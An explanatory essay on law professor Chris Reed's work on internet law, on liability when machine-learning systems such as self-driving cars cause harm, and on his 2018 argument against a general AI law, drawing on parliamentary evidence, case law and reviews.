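# Chris Reed on legal responsibility for AI and how to regulate it

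## Chris Reed and the lessons he drew from internet law, 1987 to 2018

Chris Reed is Professor of Electronic Commerce Law at Queen Mary University of London, where he has taught since 1987. He specialises in computer and internet law, and in 2016 he began to consider who should be responsible for the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes and how the state should regulate AI. His approach draws heavily on conclusions he had already reached about laws on electronic signatures, databases, electronic money and personal data.

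Regulation here means duties that the state imposes on an activity in advance and that a public body enforces, although Reed's internet writing uses the word more loosely, for any kind of legislation. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm already done. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires, while strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. Product liability is a producer's liability for harm caused by a defective product. Machine learning is software that derives its decision rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

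Reed recalled in Queen Mary University of London's *Interview with Professor Chris Reed* that the university's Centre for Commercial Law Studies had around 120 students and ten or so teachers when he joined. He became its director in 2000. The university's staff profile, *Professor Chris Reed*, records that he advised the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology in 1997–98 and represented the UK government at the Hague Conference on Private International Law. It also says that research he took part in led to two EU directives, on electronic signatures and on electronic commerce. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law.) He therefore criticised such legislation as an insider, and the signatures directive became one of his main examples of how it goes wrong.

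### What a signature is for

English law had rarely needed to define a signature. Judges compared each new method, such as initials, a printed name or a rubber stamp, with a handwritten name and decided whether it was acceptable. Electronic documents made that comparison difficult, so Reed (2000), in *What is a Signature?*, asked what the courts had been testing. They could look at form, which in effect means keeping a list of acceptable kinds of signature, or at function, which means accepting any method that serves the purpose of a signature.

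He found that the courts had moved from judging a signature by its form to judging it by its function. In *Goodman v J. Eban Ltd*, a client argued that a solicitor's bill was unenforceable because the firm had only stamped its name on it. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the stamp was enough because the solicitor had applied it intending to authenticate the bill. In an older case, a testator and his witnesses had altered a will and then traced over their original signatures with a dry pen. Everyone accepted that they meant to sign, but the court refused to recognise the act, apparently because the pen had left no mark. If a mark were still essential, nobody could sign most electronic documents.

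Reed argued that a signature must provide evidence of the signer's identity, their intention to sign, and their adoption of the document's contents. In his view, any technology that produces acceptable evidence of all three should count, so English law needed little or no amendment.

This difference affects how statutes are drafted. A statute might declare an electronic signature valid if the signer made it by public-key encryption, in which a secret number seals the document and a published number lets anyone check the seal. That statute would exclude a signature that relies on a fingerprint scan, however reliable, and would still treat encrypted signatures as valid after somebody broke the encryption and made them worthless. A statute could instead accept any method that gives reliable evidence of identity, intention and adoption. It would cover both the encrypted signature and the fingerprint,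 but each only while its evidence remained reliable.

### Why neutral wording was not enough

Lawmakers call the second style of drafting technology neutrality, and by the 2000s it was close to orthodoxy. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) objected that its supporters used the phrase in several different senses. He also questioned whether neutrality was as desirable as everyone supposed and whether it achieved what legislators wanted.

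*The Law of Unintended Consequences* (2007), a companion article, gathers official documents that support the first complaint. The US government's 1997 framework for electronic commerce called for rules that neither require nor assume a particular technology. The European Commission wrote in 1999 that legislation should set objectives and neither impose a technology nor discriminate in favour of one. Another Commission paper called for identical services to be regulated in the same way, however a company transmits them. An EU advisory committee wanted as few rules specific to new services as possible. These aims can conflict. A legislator who extends television rules to online video treats like services alike, but may well hinder the new technology.

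Reed later tried to distinguish the senses of neutrality. Lilian Edwards, a fellow internet lawyer, reviewed his 2010 article on online and offline equivalence for Jotwell, a legal scholarship review website. In her account, he distinguished "technology indifference", which means wording a rule so that it applies equally well whatever technology people use, from a broader aim that rules should not discriminate between technologies and should keep working as new ones appear. He also held that neutrality is a secondary choice, since a lawmaker first has to decide which legal principle should govern an online activity, and only then which form of rule would carry it out.

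To assess whether neutrality works, Reed examined four EU directives, on data protection, databases, electronic signatures and electronic money. He concluded that their drafters had mostly kept particular technologies out of the text, but that the directives had still adapted poorly to change. He attributed this to the drafters' built-in assumptions about who would use the technology and how. He called these assumptions an embedded business model, using "business" to mean any organised activity.

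The signatures directive shows how the problem arises. Its definitions were broad enough for encryption or biometrics, but its liability rules were written in the belief that each signer would go to an independent certification provider, prove their identity and buy one certificate for all purposes. That market never developed. Instead, companies and trade associations checked the identity of their own staff or members and passed the details to the provider, which issued the certificates.

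If an employer made this check carelessly, a stranger could lose money by relying on the false certificate. The directive made the provider liable for negligence, but the provider had not been careless. A court might decide that the provider had properly delegated the check and owed nothing, which would leave the stranger with no remedy under the directive. Or it might decide that the provider was still responsible for the check. The provider would then pay the stranger and recover the money from the employer under their contract, and to limit that risk the employer would insist that the certificates be used only within its own circle. Either outcome would have defeated the directive's purpose, which was to create signatures that strangers across Europe could trust. Reed preferred the simpler rule that whoever verifies the information should be liable for verifying it badly.

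The data protection directive restricted the "transfer" of personal data abroad, on the assumption that data leaves a country when somebody takes a copy out of it. That assumption dated from the directive's predecessors in the 1970s, when an organisation typically had one computer, a set of tapes and a few technicians with access to them. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the European Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page, which anyone in the world could read, was not a transfer. Reed pointed out that, if this was right, an outsourcing company in a country without privacy protection could work on European data remotely and the restriction would never apply.

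It is hard to say whether this last example concerns a business model or a technology, since the organisation had only one computer because of what computers were then. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, draws this distinction differently, arguing that statutes that name no technology still assume one, and that the assumption becomes visible only when a new technology arrives. Whitley (2013), in *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, found similar difficulties in drafting neutral law on electronic identity. Their agreement strengthens Reed's case that neutral wording does not futureproof a statute, but it also suggests that he was generous in treating the directives as neutral.

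Reed advised regulators to wait, if they could, until the uses of a technology had settled, an approach he called "masterly inactivity". For example, in 1996 the US decided not to regulate electronic money until it became significant in the payments market, and the business models that emerged were very different from what people had expected. He accepted that waiting is difficult when governments are under pressure to act, as the EU was when its member states began passing incompatible laws. He thought a regulator that has to act early should state openly what it assumes about the activity, distrust analogies with older industries, address human behaviour instead of institutions or status, and write at the most general level likely to work.

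### How precise rules lose their hold

Reed then focused on generality in lawmaking. On his research blog in 2009, he said his project examined the mistakes lawmakers had made about online activity and how to fix them, and he suggested that one cause was excessive precision. He made the full argument in *How to Make Bad Law* (2010), published in the *Modern Law Review*. The Society for Computers and Law published a shorter version for practitioners under the same title that year.

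Reed argued that the signatures directive did not give businesses the certainty that makes precise rules attractive, namely knowing that they have complied once they complete the checklist. He counted thirty items that the directive required before an electronic signature automatically ranked with a handwritten one: four elements in the definition, ten pieces of data in the certificate, twelve conditions for the provider and four for the signing device. An expert could objectively verify almost all of them, but businesses found other ways to deal with each other. In practice, Reed argued, someone wanting to rely on the signature would need a lawyer to say which items mattered, a technical expert to say whether the signature met them, and the lawyer again to judge whether a court would believe the expert.

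Such rules lose their influence on behaviour when people avoid the regulated activity or openly defy the rules. In 2003 the UK's Financial Services Authority tried to apply the electronic money directive to mobile phone companies, whose customers could make payments from prepaid credit. The directive barred issuers of electronic money from most other business, so a phone company that complied would have had to stop providing phone services. The companies refused, and the regulator backed down. Reed thought a third reaction was more insidious, where people meet the formal requirements and stop asking what the law is for. In 1999 Australia tried to make internet providers control indecent material, but exempted those that supplied customers with filtering software. The providers bought the software in bulk, but it worked poorly and children could get round it, and adult material remained about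 as accessible in Australia as anywhere else.

To show that this amounted to bad law and not merely inconvenient law, Reed turned to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out eight standards that rules should aim to meet if they are to govern conduct at all. Computer law, he argued, fell short on at least three:

- People should be able to understand the rules. By November 2009 the UK's data protection regulator listed 33 good practice notes and 19 technical guidance notes, besides much other material.
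- Rules should not contradict each other. UK law on surveillance set different procedures for obtaining the content of a communication and data about it, a distinction that came from older telephone technology and was often hard to draw online.
- Rules should not change too often to follow. Ministers had made 29 sets of amending or supplementary rules under the Data Protection Act 1998.

He added a further test, that most rules should achieve their aims, and gave two examples that failed it. One was the databases directive, which created a new right for makers who had invested substantially in "obtaining, verification or presentation" of the contents. The European Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that money spent on creating data did not count. The new right therefore did not protect many organisations that generate their own data, which is often the most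 valuable kind. This supports the charge of over-precision well. As Reed had observed in 2007, simply requiring substantial investment in making the database would have produced the intended result.

The US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is weaker evidence. Congress created offences of making indecent material available to minors, and gave internet providers immunity so that they could filter content safely. The courts struck down the offences but left the immunity, which later protected a provider even against a claim that it had failed to stop someone soliciting sales of child pornography. The outcome was close to the opposite of what Congress wanted. But the courts struck down the offences because they infringed the constitutional right to free speech, and vaguer drafting would probably not have saved them.

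Reed proposed to replace the duties that data protection law places on users of personal data with three sections that did not aim for precision. Nobody could use personal data except in a way they reasonably believed complied with the data protection principles. Nobody could disclose it unless they reasonably believed the recipient would do the same. Nobody could store it unless they reasonably believed that precautions would prevent misuse. This would resolve the puzzle in *Lindqvist*, since publishing data on a website and posting a disk would both be disclosures. He replied to the complaint that nobody would know whether they had complied by saying that criminal law also depends on reasonable belief, and that the first sanction could be an order to change the practice, with no fine.

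The draft is elegant but does not quite meet the objection. Reed himself had described the main duties in the existing directive as general ones, such as processing data fairly and taking reasonable security precautions, and the guidance notes had accumulated around those duties. Businesses facing the three-section law would ask the regulator what counts as a reasonable belief, and the regulator would probably end up issuing notes again. In the Society for Computers and Law version, Reed also concedes that precision is sometimes better. A company that receives a complaint about a website it hosts has to decide quickly what to do. The US copyright statute gives it a step-by-step procedure for hearing the site's owner. The EU's electronic commerce directive gave no guidance, so a sensible host would take the material down.

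### Why people obey, and whom

These articles treat loss of respect for the law as the central danger. Reed (2012) supplied the theory behind that concern in *Making Laws for Cyberspace*, arguing that law online works mainly through voluntary obedience and only secondarily through fear of enforcement. The book begins with two established schools. Cyberlibertarians denied that states could or should rule the internet, while cyberpaternalists thought states could control it, largely through the design of its technology. Reed focused instead on the large majority of users who want to act lawfully, and asked whether the law made this possible.

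Abelovský explains in his review of *Making Laws for Cyberspace* that a lawmaker must persuade users that it has legitimate authority over what they do, and must impose obligations that are meaningful in the context of their activities. A rule can lose its meaning because it is too complex, because it conflicts with a person's other obligations or, less obviously, because it is too precise. Abelovský's review is wholly favourable and does not test these claims. Yet Reed's own examples pose an obvious difficulty for the theory. The host takes a website down for fear of liability, and PayPal obtained authorisation as an electronic money issuer to avoid the risk of acting unlawfully. Companies with assets and offices respond to enforcement in ways that anonymous individuals may not. The theory probably describes ordinary users better than the firms that most internet regulation addresses.

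Edwards's review for Jotwell exposed a different weakness, in the earlier work that fed into the book. Reed had written that no major theoretical obstacle prevented equivalent copyright rules online and offline. Edwards replied that, by Reed's own criteria, equivalence depends on a balance of interests that lawmakers can identify offline and reproduce online, and that easy copying, anonymity and encryption had destroyed any such balance. Reed accepted the criticism as "entirely justified". He said he should have written that a neutral copyright law would be fairly easy to draft if the interested parties agreed on what it should provide, but that they did not. The problem extends beyond copyright, because general drafting works by directing people to the aims of the law. Where those aims are disputed, a short general rule leaves judges to settle the dispute.

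Internet users also face more than one lawmaker. In *Rethinking the Jurisprudence of Cyberspace* (2018), Reed and Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, asked who has authority to make law online and how such laws become legitimate. Andriychuk (2020), in his *Book Review*, quotes their starting point: years of asking which law applies to a situation had only ever produced the answer "some of these laws", and left open which of them a person ought to obey. States, technical bodies such as ICANN (which coordinates internet addresses), online communities and the companies that run platforms all make claims on the user.

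According to Galajdová's (2019) review of *Rethinking the Jurisprudence of Cyberspace*, Reed and Murray argued that although a statute offline takes its legitimacy chiefly from the constitution under which a legislature passed it, users online have to assess authority rule by rule, mainly by the quality of the rule. Whether they accept a rule depends on how far they see it as addressed to them, how well it fits the rest of the environment in which they act, and whether it seems fair and just. A lawmaker that wants a sharp change in behaviour needs a stronger justification, and can help its case by explaining how it balanced different groups' interests.

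In the book, Reed and Murray also disagreed with Lawrence Lessig, the American lawyer known for arguing that software code regulates behaviour much as law does. They doubted that code could ever control people perfectly, because programmers can rewrite it and users and markets push back. Their examples were spam filters, digital locks on music and changes of policy at Facebook. They therefore gave social norms a large role in their account of how behaviour is regulated.

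That emphasis creates a problem for laws meant to protect minorities. If a rule loses authority as it departs from what a community already accepts, a law against the abuse of a minority will be weakest in the communities that most need it. Reed and Murray recognised this conflict between majority and minority, and proposed that lawmakers explain how they weighed the interests on each side. An explanation may persuade a fair-minded user, but is less likely to persuade one who rejects the law's aim. Galajdová admired the book but noted that it relies heavily on existing literature and leaves questions unresolved. Cowan (2023), in a *Book Review* of the same work, called it extremely valuable but disputed the common claim that law always lags behind technology. Cowan's example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, where technology arguably had to catch up with the law.

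Reed carried three premises from this work into his writing on AI. The first is that law should address what people do with a technology, not the technology itself. The second is that lawmakers who act before a technology's uses have settled are likely to base the statute on mistaken assumptions about those uses, a concern that bears directly on his 2018 argument against a general AI law. The third is that a rule has little effect on people who cannot understand it or do not accept it as fair, which helps to explain why his later book is about fairness.

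## Who is liable when a machine-learning system causes harm, from 2016

Reed's work on who should pay for AI's mistakes dates from *Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability: Legal Liability for Machine Learning*, which he wrote with Elizabeth Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva. It appeared in Queen Mary University of London's series of legal research papers in October 2016. In 2017 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked him whether the law needed new ways to compensate people harmed by AI systems. According to Parliament's transcript, Reed replied that existing mechanisms would always work, because the law "will find somebody liable or not liable".

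This claim is modest, because a court could answer the question by finding nobody liable, and the injured person would then receive nothing. Reed worried about the evidence needed to establish fault. Lawyers would have to investigate how the AI worked, which would make litigation slow, difficult and "horribly expensive".

His article *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018) starts from the premise that replacing human decisions with AI will create new risks with unforeseeable consequences. Reed still argued that it was too early for general AI regulation and that lawmakers should work incrementally. These positions are in some tension, because negligence, the usual basis for claims over accidental injury, depends on what the defendant could have foreseen.

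Reed gave the Lords committee the example of an accident involving a self-driving car. Suppose such a car hits a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Leeds at night. Its software learned to recognise obstacles from recordings of earlier journeys, but it did not brake. Reed listed the people a victim might blame: the designer of the technology, the designer of the car, and an operator who failed to intervene.

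### Proving that somebody was careless

To succeed in negligence, the pedestrian must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, that this caused her injury, and that injury of that kind was foreseeable. Duty is rarely disputed after a road accident, because drivers owe a duty to other road users, and since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932 manufacturers have owed one to people their products may injure.

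Breach of that duty is harder to prove. If she sues the person in the driver's seat, she has to say what that person should have done. The Scottish Law Commission, which studied automated vehicles jointly with the Law Commission of England and Wales, pointed to research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it, and that they respond poorly once their attention has wandered. The commissions concluded that the law should not hold users to account for failing to notice problems while the car drives itself.

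If she sues the developer, she has to identify carelessness in how it built or tested the system. In conventional software, an expert can look for the faulty instruction and ask whether a competent programmer would have written it, but a machine-learning system may contain no such instruction. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the UKJT's draft statement on AI accepted that it may be difficult to judge whether programmers took reasonable care when the software developed through processes they themselves cannot see into.

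The pedestrian may do better to challenge a human decision than to explain the software's output. Jeremy Barnett, a barrister who gave evidence alongside Reed, described how an automated system at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $450 million in half an hour. He said US regulators concluded that the firm had started using the system before testing it properly. Similarly, the pedestrian could argue that no careful company would have released a car tested so little at night.

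She would still have to prove causation by showing that proper testing would probably have revealed the weakness, and that a corrected system would have braked in time. The evidence may be in driving logs, training data and old versions of the software that only the developer holds. As Reed pointed out, the developer may also be in another country. Obtaining and interpreting this material could cost more than the compensation she is claiming.

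Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, told the same committee that foreseeability was the deeper problem. A system that keeps learning may do things that even its developer could not reasonably foresee. In her view, this breaks the chain of causation under existing ideas of negligence, which could leave a "responsibility gap" in which an innocent person bears the loss.

For physical injuries this probably overstates the difficulty. English courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, anyone who puts a self-driving car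 on the road can foresee that it may run somebody over. Unpredictability helps a defendant more on the issue of breach, because it is hard to say which precautions were reasonable against an error that nobody could have described in advance.

The pedestrian could also ask the court to infer carelessness from the accident itself. Courts sometimes do this when the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm and such accidents don't normally happen if people take care. In an 1865 case, the inference helped a man hit by falling sacks of sugar outside a warehouse. It would help the pedestrian less, because the person in the driver's seat was not controlling the car and the developer could reply that even a well-tested system occasionally fails.

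### Defective products and dangerous things

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the pedestrian must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she does, the producer is liable no matter how careful it was, subject to certain defences.

The Act clearly covers the car, but it applies less clearly to software. Ordish (2018), in *Legal liability for machine learning in healthcare*, explains that when a manufacturer builds software into a physical product, such as a blood glucose monitor, an injured person has a good claim against the manufacturer of the whole device. Whether the Act covers standalone software is contentious, because its definition of a product points mainly to physical items. Sale of goods law oddly treats a disk containing software as goods, but not the software itself. The pedestrian's claim is therefore stronger if the car left the factory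 with the fault than if the fault arrived later in a download from another company.

She must then prove the defect. The Act treats a product as defective if it is not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect, and it is unclear what they are entitled to expect of a self-driving car. If a court judged the car by its overall record, a car that has fewer accidents per mile than human drivers might not be defective, even if it hit someone any attentive driver would have seen. The court could instead ask whether the car should have avoided this particular accident, and a single obvious failure might then be enough to prove a defect. Reed told the committee that society would allow self-driving cars only once it thought them safer than human drivers. If he was right, the manufacturer could cite that safety record in its defence.

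The producer can also escape liability if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, or if scientific and technical knowledge at that time would not have allowed a producer to discover it. Both defences may apply to machine learning, since a system that receives updates or keeps learning may become dangerous after the sale, and a developer may argue that no known test would have exposed the error.

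English law imposes strict liability for a few specific dangers, but none of these rules covers the accident in Leeds. Under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, a person who keeps something dangerous on land may be liable if it escapes. The rule does not cover personal injury because it protects interests in land, and a car on a public road has not escaped from anyone's property. The Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, applies only to animals. Its approach is appealing for unpredictable machines, but Parliament would have to legislate to create an equivalent for AI.

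### Why cars were an exception

Reed thought the problem was fairly easy to solve for cars. He referred the committee to the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill, which would have made the insurer pay the victim without proof of fault and let it dispute liability afterwards with anyone else it thought responsible. The bill lapsed at the 2017 general election, but Parliament enacted the same scheme in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

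Under the 2018 Act, the pedestrian claims against the car's insurer. She must prove that the Act covers the car, that the car was insured and driving itself at the time, and that it at least partly caused the accident that injured her. She does not have to show that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. If she crossed without looking, the court can reduce her compensation, as in an ordinary claim. If the owner had neglected a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay her but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

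The insurer can then recover from the manufacturer only if the manufacturer would have been liable to the pedestrian, so the insurer, rather than the pedestrian, has to prove negligence or a defect. It faces the difficulties already described, but it is better placed to overcome them because it sees many similar accidents and can pay for experts. Reed noted that insurance can also put pressure on developers, because buyers will avoid a car if crashes that nobody can explain make it expensive to insure.

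The pedestrian might still have to argue about causation, because the Act does not define when an automated vehicle causes an accident. If she had stumbled into the path of a car that was driving faultlessly, a court would have to decide whether the car's presence on the road was enough to cause the accident.

Reed usually distrusted legislation that arrived before a technology was in general use, as this Act did. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, explains why cars were different. Compensation for road accidents in England and Wales combines the law of negligence with compulsory insurance, and courts hold drivers to a standard so high that it can approach strict liability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent driver. When a car drives itself there is no negligent driver, so a system that reliably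 compensates most victims would leave some of them without compensation. Parliament could foresee this without predicting much about how the technology would develop.

The exception is also consistent with what Reed told the committee about regulation. He accepted that a few activities need rules in advance to make them possible. He could recall only one law of that kind that had worked, the EU's electronic commerce directive, and he said it worked because it mostly made it easier for people to do what they already wanted to do. The 2018 Act similarly makes it easier to put automated cars on the road by settling in advance who pays the victim.

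Reed did not want to extend the exception to every machine that contains AI. Lord Levene, a former chairman of the Lloyd's insurance market, asked him about the fridge suspected of starting the Grenfell Tower fire. Reed replied that the fridge was not thought to have contained AI, that electrical safety rules already covered such appliances, and that adding AI would probably not increase the danger much. He thought automated decisions that infringe people's rights against discrimination would be much harder to deal with.

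Reed also mentioned New Zealand, which compensates people for injuries regardless of fault. Such a scheme would cover the pedestrian whether or not a car was driving itself. *Automated vehicle liability and AI* criticises Parliament for giving too little consideration to alternatives before it passed the 2018 Act. The criticism has some force, since the Act may contain an embedded business model of the kind Reed had found in EU directives. The Act works best when the car's owner and manufacturer are different. If one company develops the software, runs the cars as taxis and buys the insurance, an insurer trying to recover its money would be pursuing its own customer.

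### Users who cannot foresee the error

The 2018 Act does not cover people harmed by other kinds of AI, who must rely on the general law that Reed thought adequate. The American law professor Andrew Selbst challenged that view in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). He argued that debate about AI and injury had focused on autonomous vehicles and their manufacturers and had sidelined people who use AI in their work, such as doctors. Negligence claims against these users are difficult because users cannot foresee the particular errors an AI system will make, and because there are limits to how well a person can supervise a computer.

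Suppose the car in Leeds only assists its driver, who must watch the road, so the 2018 Act does not apply. After hours of faultless driving, the software misses the pedestrian without warning. If no reasonable person could have reacted in time, the driver was not careless and the claim against them fails.

English courts may be less forgiving than this argument assumes. They hold learners to the standard of a competent driver, so they might well say that a driver who uses an assistance system must still watch the road. Ordish describes a similar approach in medicine. If software fails to warn of a dangerous interaction between drugs, the doctor remains liable for any foreseeable injury because the doctor decided to prescribe. Companies may face the same risk. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* quotes a UK government review's early finding that businesses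 may be "on the hook" for risks that they cannot fully understand or mitigate. In England, then, the immediate danger may be that users are held liable for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. If judges come to regard that as unfair and relax the standard, victims will bear the loss, as Selbst feared.

The best reply open to Reed starts from a principle he put to the Lords committee, that law always applies to people and how they use technology, so there will always be someone who can be held responsible. A doctor may be unable to foresee a particular error, but a hospital can ask how often a system makes errors, and with which patients, before buying it. A hospital that does not ask has been careless when it could have taken care. The developer can make similar checks before releasing the system. Courts would then examine the decision to adopt the system as well as the conduct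 of the last person to use it.

This answers much of Selbst's argument, but not the case in which everyone has been careful. A rare error may injure a patient even though the developer tested the system thoroughly, the hospital checked the results and the doctor followed the instructions. Barnett rejected Yeung's claim that a gap already existed, but expected one to appear when trading systems interact in ways that nobody can predict. Reed could reply that negligence has never compensated people for accidents that were nobody's fault, but this becomes harder to defend if organisations replace human judgement with AI and such accidents become more common. Reed would then need to support either legislation for other activities, as he did for cars, or a wider no-fault scheme.

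### The law in December 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles, as the two law commissions recommended. An authorised company is responsible for how its vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for many driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. The Act keeps the rule that the insurer pays first, but applies it to authorised vehicles instead of those ministers list under the 2018 Act. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it expected to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

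There has been no comparable legislation on other AI systems. New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018) reported that the Lords committee thought liability law might need reform. The committee repeated Reed's warning that getting answers from designers abroad could make litigation slow and expensive, but it did not share his confidence that existing law would cope. Yeung had urged the committee to ask the Law Commission to examine the subject, and in July 2025 the commission published a discussion paper on AI. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its concern that there may be harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". The Law Commission (2025) also warned that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to get, which could stop projects from starting or leave victims dependent on government help. It did not propose a new law,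 but mentioned AI liability as a possible future project.

The UKJT's final statement is closer to Reed's position. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the final version broadly keeps the draft's views, including that English common law is flexible enough to provide certainty as technology changes. The statement has persuasive weight because of who prepared it, but no court has to follow it.

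According to Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce also concluded that strict liability under the 1987 Act typically applies only when AI is part of a tangible product. Most standalone AI services fall outside the Act, which leaves people with little protection unless they can prove fault. The Law Commission is reviewing the product liability rules, so this may change. Reed thought the answers were more difficult for discrimination. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has taken evidence about AI on this issue, but Parliament has not created a new right to compensation.

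The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether or not it is part of a physical object. When a court assesses whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive also addresses the problem of evidence that Reed identified. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A pedestrian injured by a new self-driving car will therefore have an easier product liability claim in France than in England.

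The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes that the Commission has withdrawn the proposal and that the EU AI Act does not deal with private claims for compensation. Someone harmed by a business's careless use of AI still depends mainly on member states' national laws.

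## The case for explanation instead of a general AI law, 2017 to 2018

The House of Lords committee on AI questioned Reed, Karen Yeung and Jeremy Barnett on 17 October 2017. The chairman first asked what opportunities and risks AI created for the law. Reed said there were no opportunities, because the law has to follow society and usually fails when it tries to lead. According to the transcript from UK Parliament (2017), he thought the biggest risk was "rushing into regulation too early".

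Reed wanted lawmakers to take each activity separately and ask how much it could harm society and individuals. He thought the state was right to regulate financial markets heavily and eBay lightly, because people can lose their life savings in the markets but usually only a few pounds on eBay. By the same reasoning, cars and medical diagnosis need rules, which they already have. A smart fridge that plans meals does not, since an owner who dislikes the meals can turn it off.

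Barnett wanted a single regulator for algorithms in every sector. He compared it to the Health and Safety Executive, which he credited with making building sites safe, and said the new regulator could be strict with financial trading and lenient with education. He worried most about self-learning systems whose owners had gone bankrupt or disappeared, and he wanted a way to switch them off. He also suggested a court might hold an algorithm itself responsible, as it can hold a company responsible. Reed replied with a story by the humorist A. P. Herbert, in which a computer decides a case against itself and then suggests that the judge take the money from its earnings.

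Yeung disagreed about the urgency. She said some law already applied to automated decisions but doubted it was adequate. She argued that technology companies were releasing products before they were ready in order to dominate the market, and that nobody was effectively governing the values built into them. Reed did not accept that it was already too late to act, but he admitted that his Facebook feed and Google results were starting to concern him because he could not tell how the companies filtered them. His method of relying on the rules for each activity had least to offer for social networks, the area that worried him most. He called their regulation "intractable", mainly because it meant regulating private conversation.

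Yeung ended by asking for the Law Commission review and an oversight body of the kind the British Academy and the Royal Society had proposed. Reed ended by asking the committee to find ways to encourage developers to make AI decisions explainable, since courts would need explanations to settle many questions of liability.

He developed both points in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018), which advises against general AI regulation, meaning one set of rules or one regulator for all uses of AI. A donation from Microsoft funded the research, but it is unlikely to explain that advice, because Reed had been telling lawmakers to wait since at least 2007.

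### Three arguments against a general AI law

Reed argued that unknown risks cannot give a regulator a mandate, because a regulator needs to know what harm to prevent and Parliament cannot specify that harm if nobody can foresee what AI will do. *Shaping new norms for AI* similarly warns that the law could easily be too strict or too loose because AI's abilities are hard to predict even in the near future.

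This is a good argument against detailed duties, but a weaker one against a body that investigates risks by collecting accident reports or requiring tests. Some risks were also well known by 2018, and Parliament could have given a regulator a mandate to deal with them. The legal scholar Miriam Buiten, in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), explains that software trained on past hiring decisions may learn to prefer men, and software trained on arrest records may reproduce racial differences in arrest rates.

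He next argued that laws made in anticipation of a technology have a poor record. Besides the directives he had criticised for years, he cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which he told the Lords entrenched the kind of computing he had learned in the mid-1970s. *Shaping new norms for AI* gives a much older example, the Locomotive Act 1865. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines in mind, but the Act remained in force until 1896, after the first petrol cars had appeared.

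Reed took most of his examples from computer law, however, and regulation of other technologies has a better record. Andrew Murray, Reed's co-author in 2018, and his fellow law professor Julia Black point out in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (2019) that Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896 and that states held an international conference on regulating it in 1906. Medicines and medical devices need approval before they go on sale. A statute can also leave room for change. *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time* describes EU telecommunications regimes that let the responsible agency adjust companies' duties as technology and markets develop. Reed's historical argument therefore counts against fixed, detailed rules more than against having a regulator.

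His strongest argument against a general AI law was that it would cover too much. AI can be part of a car, a trading system or a fridge, and he told the Lords that a law on algorithms could end up "regulating the whole of life". *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Stanford University study panel that also thought regulating AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary with its use.

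Better drafting would not easily solve this. Buiten notes that people once regarded chess programs as AI, but chess now seems a fairly easy problem for a computer. If the definition depended on autonomy, courts would have to decide whether it covered an ordinary car that keeps its distance from the one in front.

Even so, the argument only works against a law that imposes the same duties on everything it classes as AI. A legislature can reserve the demanding duties for uses that may cause serious harm, as the EU later did in its AI Act. Barnett's regulator could have exempted fridges. Reed's own comparison between eBay and the financial markets suggests how to distinguish those uses from the rest.

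### Explaining a decision before or after it

Instead of a general AI law, Reed wanted to make existing law work better by ensuring that people could explain AI decisions. He distinguished ex ante transparency, which means explaining before a system is used how it will reach its decisions, from ex post transparency, which means explaining afterwards how it reached a particular decision. He told the Lords that ex ante transparency is very expensive and ex post transparency much cheaper, and that a law that confused the two might require something unnecessary.

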